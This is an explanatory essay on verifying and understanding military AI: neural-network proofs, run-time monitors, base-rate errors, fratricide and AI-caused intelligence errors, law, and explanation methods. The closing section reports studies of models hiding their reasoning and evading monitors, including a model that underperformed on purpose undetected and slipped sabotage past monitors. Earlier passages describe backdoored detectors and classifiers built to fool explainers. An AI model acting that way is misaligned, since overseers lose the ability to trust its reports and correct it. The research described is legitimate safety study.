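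*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, checked rules that the networks ought to obey. Under one rule, a network must never rank "clear of conflict" first when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying towards the drone at speed.

A proof is possible because each of a network's 300 hidden units does a simple calculation. It takes a weighted sum z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the set of positive units is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether any input in the region breaks the rule. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

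Reluplex avoids most of them. It first treats each unit's input and output as separate unknowns and looks for an input that breaks the rule. It then corrects the units whose values don't match, one at a time, and considers the positive and zero cases separately only for units that still don't match after repeated corrections. Many units never need this. For example, if z = a − b, with a between 0.6 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.4, then z is at least 0.2, so only the positive case can occur. The search ends with either an input that breaks the rule or a proof that none exists.

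Katz and colleagues proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks they tested it on. They also found that one network violated another rule. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have repeated that advice or given the all-clear, but for at least one input it did neither.

Within its region, a proof is much stronger than 300 clean trials because it also covers the inputs an enemy would pick. It can also be quicker to repeat after an update. But it applies only to the numbers that reach the network. If the other aircraft broadcasts a false position, the network will give correct advice for a situation that does not exist. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can also fail on a real computer, which rounds numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs that fooled networks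 in ways a verifier had supposedly ruled out.

Larger networks are harder to verify, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Newer tools calculate bounds for whole layers at once on graphics processors. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2024) reports that eight teams entered tools for 20 sets of problems. Since 2022 the yearly contest has included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. VGG-16 is far larger than a network with 300 hidden units, but the aim is only to prove that certain small changes to one particular photograph cannot change its label.

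### Why "is a launcher" can't be proved

The ACAS Xu rules work because every input has a physical meaning, so anyone who knows the distance, directions and speeds can say which advice would be dangerous. A single pixel has no such meaning. To prove that the detector always recognises a launcher, an engineer would have to define X as the set of all pictures that show a launcher, but developers trained the detector because they had no such definition.

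Engineers therefore settle for guaranteeing that small changes to the pixels of each known picture won't alter its label, as with randomised smoothing. Guarantees for 10,000 pictures of launchers still won't cover a photograph taken from a slightly different angle, because moving the camera changes most of the pixels.

*Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) offers a partial solution. The study examined a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft on the ground. A second network, placed in front of the first, generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position. The inputs to the combined network are physical quantities again, so a tool can check every position in a range. A force could try the same with pictures of a launcher from every angle and height. The proof would cover only launchers as the second network draws them, and those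 drawings may leave out mud, netting and yellow squares. The force would have to test whether the drawings resemble real launchers closely enough, and that test would have the same limits as any other trial.

### A simple program that can take over

Run-time assurance is a way to keep an aircraft within set limits when nobody can prove that the learned model flying it is safe. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft and hands control to a basic backup controller when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which they can write as ordinary code with ordinary requirements.

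US F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System overrides a human pilot, but the method would be the same for a machine-learning controller. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started an emergency climb now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

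A drone could use the same method to stay inside a permitted area. If it flies at speed v, the backup takes t seconds to react and it can brake at a rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 4 + 40 = 44 metres to stop. The monitor that keeps it inside its permitted area has to act at least that far from the boundary, plus a margin for error in the drone's measured position. That margin is usually a few metres, so counterfeit satellite signals that shift the measured position by 800 metres could take the drone well outside the area before the monitor reacted. The monitor therefore needs a position source that the same spoofer cannot affect.

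Monitors can also track the model's performance. The National Academies study suggests this for backdoors that degrade a model generally, and recommends that testers simulate such an attack to check whether the monitoring catches it. Monitoring would probably miss a backdoor that hides only marked launchers, since the model would still detect everything else normally.

Run-time assurance also can't prevent a strike on the wrong target within the permitted limits. Suppose the drone is within its approved area, height and hours when its detector labels a timber lorry "missile launcher". The drone isn't about to cross any limit, so the monitor does nothing. Engineers could add a rule that the drone may strike only launchers, but the monitor would need a detector to apply it. A second detector might label the lorry differently and so stop the strike, but if both detectors were trained on similar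 pictures, they may well make the same mistake.

Cruder rules still help. The monitor can forbid strikes near listed hospitals, limit the number of strikes per flight, or reject objects that are much too short to be a launcher. The length rule would not reject the timber lorry, which is about as long as a launcher.

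## Why do commanders need to understand what a system will do?

If a detector labels a timber lorry "missile launcher" and no monitor stops the strike, the commander who reads the report is the last check. Commanders can't make that check by reading millions of weights, but they can learn how often the detector makes this mistake and whether a person or a program wrote the report. People call both kinds of knowledge "transparency", but they also use the word for information that mainly operators or investigators need.

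### Four kinds of transparency

*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the meanings of transparency in debates on military AI. These meanings overlap a good deal, so four separate questions are more useful to someone handling the launcher report.

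| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the system do in these conditions? | How often is a launcher alert right in this area? |
| Explanation | Why did it give this output? | Which part of the picture produced the label? |
| Provenance | Where did the data and the conclusion come from? | Which drone took the picture, and did software write the summary? |
| Reconstruction | What happened, and in what order? | What was on the screen when the commander approved the strike? |

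A commander decides whether to send the drone and how much to trust its output, so they most need to predict how it will behave. When a finished report arrives from elsewhere, the commander also needs to know its provenance. An operator needs to predict how the detector will behave over the next few minutes, at the drone's current height and in the current light. Explanations of single outputs are most useful to the operator. If software highlights the lorry's load as the reason for the label, the operator can look again and see that the load is logs, not launch tubes.

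A lawyer reviewing a weapon before it enters service needs evidence of how it will behave, while a lawyer advising on a particular strike needs to know where the intelligence came from. An investigator needs records, including the stored picture and the exact model weights. With these, the investigator can run the detector again, get the same label, and then remove parts of the picture to see which removals change the label. This works even if the model is opaque, provided that the drone saved the records and returned.

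One kind of transparency does not guarantee another. For example, software may display a reason for every label even though nobody knows how often the labels are wrong in snow.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the best-known study of the subject. It starts from the demand that military AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It then distinguishes two senses of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions.

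A drone searching a forest may find launchers as often as it did in trials, even if nobody can predict which way it will turn at the next clearing. A commander can accept unpredictable turns if the drone stays inside its area. An error rate that triples in snow is a much more serious surprise. Holland Michel also treats understanding as a relation between a system and a person, so a detector that its engineer understands may baffle an infantry captain. How much understanding is enough remained an open question, and UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduced the study, noted that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold.

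### What "95%" leaves out

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. Its detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 vehicles. On average it will flag 9.5 launchers and 19.8 other vehicles:

share of alerts that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

Only about a third of the alerts are for actual launchers. A commander who has heard that the detector is "95% accurate" will probably assume that 95 alerts in 100 are right, and so will trust each alert far too much. The 95% is the share of launchers that the detector finds.

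Overall accuracy is no better a guide. This detector is correct for 98% of the vehicles, but a broken one that never reported a launcher would be correct for 99%.

The base rate, here 10 launchers in 1,000 vehicles, causes the trouble. Writing the calculation in odds separates what the detector contributes from what the battlefield contributes:

odds after an alert = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

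The odds before the alert are 10 to 990, or about 0.01. An alert multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, which gives odds of about 0.48 to 1, or a 32% chance. Even if the detector's error rates are the same everywhere, the chance that an alert is correct can vary widely from place to place because the odds before the alert differ.

| Launchers per 1,000 vehicles | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
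| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 300 | 95% |

The developer can measure the factor of 47.5 in trials, but the number of launchers in the area has to come from the commander's own intelligence staff and may be little more than a guess. An enemy can also make the alerts less reliable without tampering with the detector. If it put out forty inflatable launchers and the detector flagged them as often as real ones, they would add 38 false alerts and cut the share of alerts that are correct to 14%.

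Knowing this, a commander can ask for a second sensor check. If a thermal camera with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 47.5 and the chance that the vehicle is a real launcher reaches 96%. If the two systems make the same mistakes, the second alert adds no information. The commander can also rely heavily on the absence of an alert, since only about one unflagged vehicle in 1,900 is a launcher.

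### Patriot batteries in 2003

Air-defence crews faced this problem in Iraq with software that used no learned models. The US Patriot system tracks approaching objects by radar and classifies them using rules that engineers wrote. In automatic mode it can launch missiles without a further order. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

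A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just the few Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

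In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), radar data produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers brought to a ready state so that they could fire if necessary. But the system was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it fired without an order to do so. To prevent this, the officer needed to know that the system would fire once its launchers were ready, but not how its software classified targets.

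In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews' procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

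John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the problem for years afterwards, put much of the blame on training by drill. Crews rehearsed a fixed sequence of actions but had little practice in judging when the software was likely to be wrong. Drills are cheaper and easier to grade, which may be why they are hard to replace.

Warships have similar problems. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming cruise missile.

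### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and had come from a chatbot.

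An analyst in Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

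The account rests on four unnamed sources, and only two of them described the boarding party. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond either. Dozens of other outlets have retold the story, but they all depend on CNN, so they do not strengthen the evidence.

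CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the claim a hallucination, but other accounts are consistent with a simpler error, such as misreading an ambiguous item on the manifest.

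None of CNN's sources reported any enemy deception, and no one has disclosed a forged manifest, an instruction hidden in a document or a poisoned model. A month earlier, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, had warned that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In this case, one of the command's own analysts supplied the false information, apparently in good faith.

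The intelligence about the manifest was real, but the report did not show the provenance of the conclusion the chatbot drew from it. The analyst put that conclusion into the standard format, so readers could not tell a program's inference from an analyst's reading of the source. The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it like any other. A digital signature would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed that the command had issued the report, which was true. Readers needed to see the original intelligence, with a note of which statements a chatbot had produced.

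Considering base rates might also have prompted officials to check the claim earlier. Very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If one in 10,000 did, and a chatbot found 95% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about one in 100 of the ships it flagged would be carrying such parts. Officials found the mistake by checking the source material, which they could have done before launching aircraft.

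### What the law requires

The laws of war have no special rule for learned models, but they require armed forces to find out what their weapons will do. The clearest statement of this duty is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

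The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Pentagon policy nevertheless requires legal reviews of new weapons, and the department's law-of-war manual calls for feasible precautions in attack.

To decide whether a force can aim a drone at launchers and not at lorries, a legal reviewer needs to know how often, and in what conditions, the detector confuses them. If the model is opaque, this evidence has to come from trials. The treaty does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new, so it is unclear when a detector that a force retrains every few weeks would need another review.

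Article 57 applies to each attack. It sets no percentage, and what is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. But if two alerts in three are wrong, a commander who has a second sensor and ten minutes to spare but uses neither will find it hard to argue that they did everything feasible. A conscientious commander who mistakenly believes that 95% of alerts are right may see no need for the extra check, and so skip a precaution that the law requires.

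Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Mistakes by these weapons could still kill people, though they may seem less serious because the weapons mostly shoot at machines. The Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles when they shot down crewed aircraft.

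*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement that people be able to explain how an autonomous weapon functions. This would prohibit some systems outright and give reviewers and courts an explanation to examine. But a state might have to give up a well-tested opaque detector while keeping a less reliable one whose errors are easy to explain.

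### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every target. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear feedback on the system's status. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

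The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires commanders to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. It also requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) points out that the directive does not specify how they are to acquire this understanding.

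According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the first version, from 2012, listed enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that can lead to an "unintended engagement". The term means using force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

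In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, issued on 5 June, ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The directive's 2023 text would not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because it governs weapons, and a chatbot that summarises a manifest is not a weapon, even if people with weapons act on the summary. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not cover the use of AI in general or set specific testing protocols for it. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, proposes treating the chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would bring in tools such as Maven, but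 reviewers would have much more to review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already confuse the terms.

U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would set review and verification requirements for both military AI capabilities and autonomous weapons.

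### Faster adoption, no common check

The Pentagon's broader policy is to spread AI quickly. In January 2026 Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force. Schuler says the strategy includes decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and a project to turn intelligence into military capability faster. Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". More than 1.3 million personnel used the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*.

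The department has also kept its principles for responsible AI, under which systems should be traceable, reliable and governable, and people remain responsible for using them with judgement. These principles do not contradict the strategy on paper, but CNN's sources described a force in which different organisations use different AI systems under different safety rules, with no single standard for checking their output. The sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. One complained that there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

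Programmers in the same department have clearer instructions. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and each project must record the models and versions it used, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. An equivalent rule for intelligence would have put the chatbot's name on the ship report and marked its conclusion as unverified. Some commands may already have such a rule, but the command that issued the ship report evidently lacked one that worked.

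A rule would also need people to carry it out. In the war with Iran, AI-assisted targeting missed a note identifying one target as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, responded that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

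### Is it irresponsible to use an opaque system?

Critics of opaque systems argue that whoever orders a strike is responsible for it and should be able to give a reason for thinking that the target is a launcher. If the only reason is a model's output that nobody can explain, they argue, the commander has given up the part of the decision that most needed a reason. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) also lists opaque reasoning and misjudged trust among the weaknesses that can put compliance with the law of armed conflict at risk.

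Defenders of opaque systems reply that a good record is also a reason to trust one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Engineers could have read the Patriot's classification rules line by line, but the crews still did not know when the software was likely to be wrong. Transparent rules are therefore not enough for responsible use, though whether they are necessary is still disputed.

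Wood argues that they are not. He draws on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" for judgements about whether someone is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. Wood thinks an opaque targeting system could be trusted in at least three of these ways. Tests can show that it is capable and, if they cover enough conditions, reliable. If it consistently holds back when a target is unclear or civilians are near, people might even call it ethical, though he admits the word is awkward for a machine. People also trust one another without being able to see into each other's minds.

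Wood compares this kind of trust to a handler's trust in a military dog. Nobody can know a dog's reasons, and a dog may disobey, but armies have long worked with dogs. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing far less about why animals behave as they do. Wood thinks long familiarity gives handlers a sense of when something is wrong.

Wood wants future handlers to be present while engineers train the system, so they can see its data and its mistakes. They should also try hard to trick it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions are safe enough to "take off the leash" and would be responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Explanations from the system may help a handler who already knows it well, but Wood warns that they may also create a false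 sense of security.

Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A fault in one AI system can spread to many networked weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, whereas an AI system may fail because of electronic warfare or poisoned data. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

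These differences weaken his case more than he acknowledges. A frightened dog usually shows its fear, and its handler learns the signs. A detector with a backdoor gives no such warning, so the handler's misplaced confidence in it would grow over months of use. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment has regular cues and people get good feedback. An enemy who spoofs signals and paints vehicles is trying to make those cues unreliable, and a drone crew may never learn whether it hit a launcher or a decoy.

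Updates add a further difficulty, because new weights can change a system's behavior overnight so that what its operators have learned about it no longer applies. It would help if operators took part in the retraining, but only if the force updates the model rarely enough for them to get to know each version.

Familiarity is still likely to help with ordinary faults. A handler who has watched the detector fail in snow and mistake timber lorries for launchers should be quicker to doubt it than someone who has only read that it is 95% accurate. Wood calls his account a sketch and accepts that only research on real teams can show how much explanations would add.

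*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) asks when a commander should use an opaque AI-enabled system at all. It distinguishes opacity in practice, where a particular user lacks the time or training to follow the system, from opacity in principle, where nobody could follow it. The Patriot was opaque to its crews only in practice, but large learned models are usually opaque in both ways.

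By default, Wood and Rebera would not deploy an opaque system. They argue that a commander should look first to human subordinates or conventional software, and use the opaque system only if it clearly improves matters. To make this more precise, they treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload and recovers with rest. They imagine a commander who is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. She might then let software sort the reconnaissance reports, or let it handle the whole targeting process, but only against incoming missiles and drones.

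They also give her a way to review her choices. If her remaining capacity for judgement is measured on a scale from 100 down to 0, a commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0. If she has plenty left, she delegated too much. Wood and Rebera hope this will keep people from losing their skills by relying on machines when they don't need to. If a commander lacks the character to make such decisions, her superiors should take the system away.

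A commander who followed this advice would start using an opaque system just when she was least able to supervise it. If she planned to finish with no energy left, she would be too tired to catch the error when the software labelled an airliner as a missile. She would also have to judge how tired she was, which tired people do badly. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers who slept six hours a night or less for two weeks kept getting worse at tests of attention, while their own ratings of sleepiness largely levelled off.

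The default would also be hard to maintain in an "AI-first" force, where AI tools are already running when a commander comes on shift. She would have to decide to switch them off, perhaps against the wishes of superiors who want faster results.

Wood and Rebera do have a partial answer, because they allow limits on where, when and against what a system may act. Before an operation, rested staff could set those limits and agree to hand particular tasks to software once reports arrive faster than a certain rate. The commander would then not have to assess her own fatigue during a battle. But this replaces much of her judgement with a rule, and Wood and Rebera think rules can support judgement but not replace it.

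## Do explanations of opaque models give commanders that understanding?

Engineers can attach an explanation to a model's output without making the model easier to understand. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that counted most towards the label, which could prompt an operator to look again at a timber lorry's load. This works only if the explanation matches what the model did and the operator uses it well, and experiments have cast doubt on both.

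*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one output, from global ones, which cover the whole model. An operator checking an alert needs a local explanation. A commander deciding whether to send the drone would get more from a global one, but the best-known methods are local.

### Explaining one alert

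The simplest heat maps use a gradient, as attackers do, to find the pixels where a small change in brightness would alter the launcher score most, and colour them red. Another kind works without access to the model's weights. The software covers one small square of the picture at a time, as a patch-masking defence does, and records how far the score falls.

LIME, a method from 2016, covers many regions at once. It makes hundreds of copies of the picture, greys out a different random set of regions in each, and fits a simple sum to the detector's scores:

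score ≈ a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The regions with the largest a's are the explanation.

SHAP, from 2017, borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose the lorry has two parts, its load and its chassis. The launcher score is 10% with both covered, 50% with only the load visible, 20% with only the chassis visible and 90% with both visible. The load adds 40 points if it appears first and 70 if it appears second. SHAP averages the two orders:

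load = ½ (50 − 10) + ½ (90 − 20) = 55 points

chassis = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (90 − 50) = 25 points

The two values add up to 80 percentage points, the whole rise from 10% to 90%. With 30 regions there are over a billion combinations, so the software usually uses only a sample of them.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the label, for example "with the ends of the load covered, this would be a lorry". The software has to search among changes that mean something to a person, because the smallest change in pixels that altered the label would produce an adversarial example, and an operator might not be able to see the difference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with software agents, found benefits in counterfactuals and shortcomings in confidence scores.

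### Heat maps that ignored the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A heat map that explains the classifier should change completely as the classifier loses what it learned. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed until the randomisation reached the layers nearest the input.

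Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture, much as a simple edge-detecting program would. An operator would probably find such a map convincing, because a person would expect a good detector to pick out a neat outline of a launcher.

A map that passes this test still shows only where in the image the evidence was. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Similarly, a map that marks the lorry's load doesn't show whether the network treated it as tubes or logs.

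LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, because both feed the model artificial inputs that it would never receive in use. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that detected these inputs. On real records of criminal defendants, one classifier based its decisions on race. On the artificial records it used a harmless feature, and the explanations largely hid its reliance on race. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. A dishonest supplier could similarly build a detector that misses launchers marked with a yellow square but works correctly whenever part of the picture is greyed out.

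### What a confidence score is worth

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each alert. The score is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 alerts scored at 90% are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that many accurate networks were badly overconfident. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

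Temperature scaling is a cheap repair. The detector turns a raw score z into a confidence, and engineers divide z by a number T that they choose using labelled pictures the detector has not trained on:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence for a raw score of +3 from 95% to 82%, but doesn't change the label. In the 2017 study, this adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 1.3 percentage points.

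The repair works only while conditions resemble those in the labelled pictures. Suppose engineers calibrate the detector on a range where 300 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, and it correctly reports 95% confidence in an alert. If the force then sends the drone to an area where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, the correct confidence for the same alert falls to 31% because launchers are rarer there, but the screen still shows 95%. An enemy can also raise the score directly with an adversarial example.

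Even a correct score doesn't settle what to do. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a study of computer-security alerts, use a standard rule for when to act on one:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a launcher is ten times as bad as wasting a look, the force should send a second sensor whenever confidence exceeds 1/11, or 9%. For a strike, a false alarm may be the worse error. If hitting a lorry is ten times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. A 31% alert therefore justifies another look but not a strike.

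Chowdhury and Tanvir found that their rule greatly reduced losses in simulation. But no real analysts took part, and the simulation assumed that analysts who saw raw confidence scores would act only on scores above 70%. The result supports the arithmetic more than any claim about how people would react to the display.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation would have to be equivalent to the model to match it on every input. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Her examples include a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and past offences about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool used in American courts.

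The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. David Gunning, who managed DARPA's research on explanations, told Communications of the ACM that he thought there was an "inherent trade-off". Rudin considers the trade-off a myth for data such as court records, where each column already has a meaning. Her case is weaker for camera images, because individual pixels have no such meaning.

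ProtoPNet, a network that Rudin helped develop, labels a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. In identifying 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. If a detector that finds 95% of launchers found 3.5 percentage points fewer, it would miss 85 in every 1,000 instead of 50. A commander might accept that in order to see that the timber lorry got its label because its load resembled a particular launch tube. But *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that the similarity such a network computes can differ from the similarity a person sees.

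Explanation methods can sometimes improve accuracy. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a technique that checks whether a classifier uses the same kind of evidence as it did in training. The technique raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft types from 87.5% to 88.9%.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model produces this text the same way as any other text, so it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

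Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, traced groups of internal features as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The researchers also reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is far from being a tool an intelligence officer could use.

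*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested stated reasoning on a larger scale. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving a professor's opinion. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

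Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models had much more trouble hiding their reasons when a task required several written steps. A tool doesn't need to write out such steps to leave one launcher out of a summary.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new flagship model had become harder to monitor in this way. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines the problem as the chain of thought containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. According to The Stack, the card calls the decrease "substantial".

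According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring in tests, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes get certain acts of sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk lies mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall and drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.

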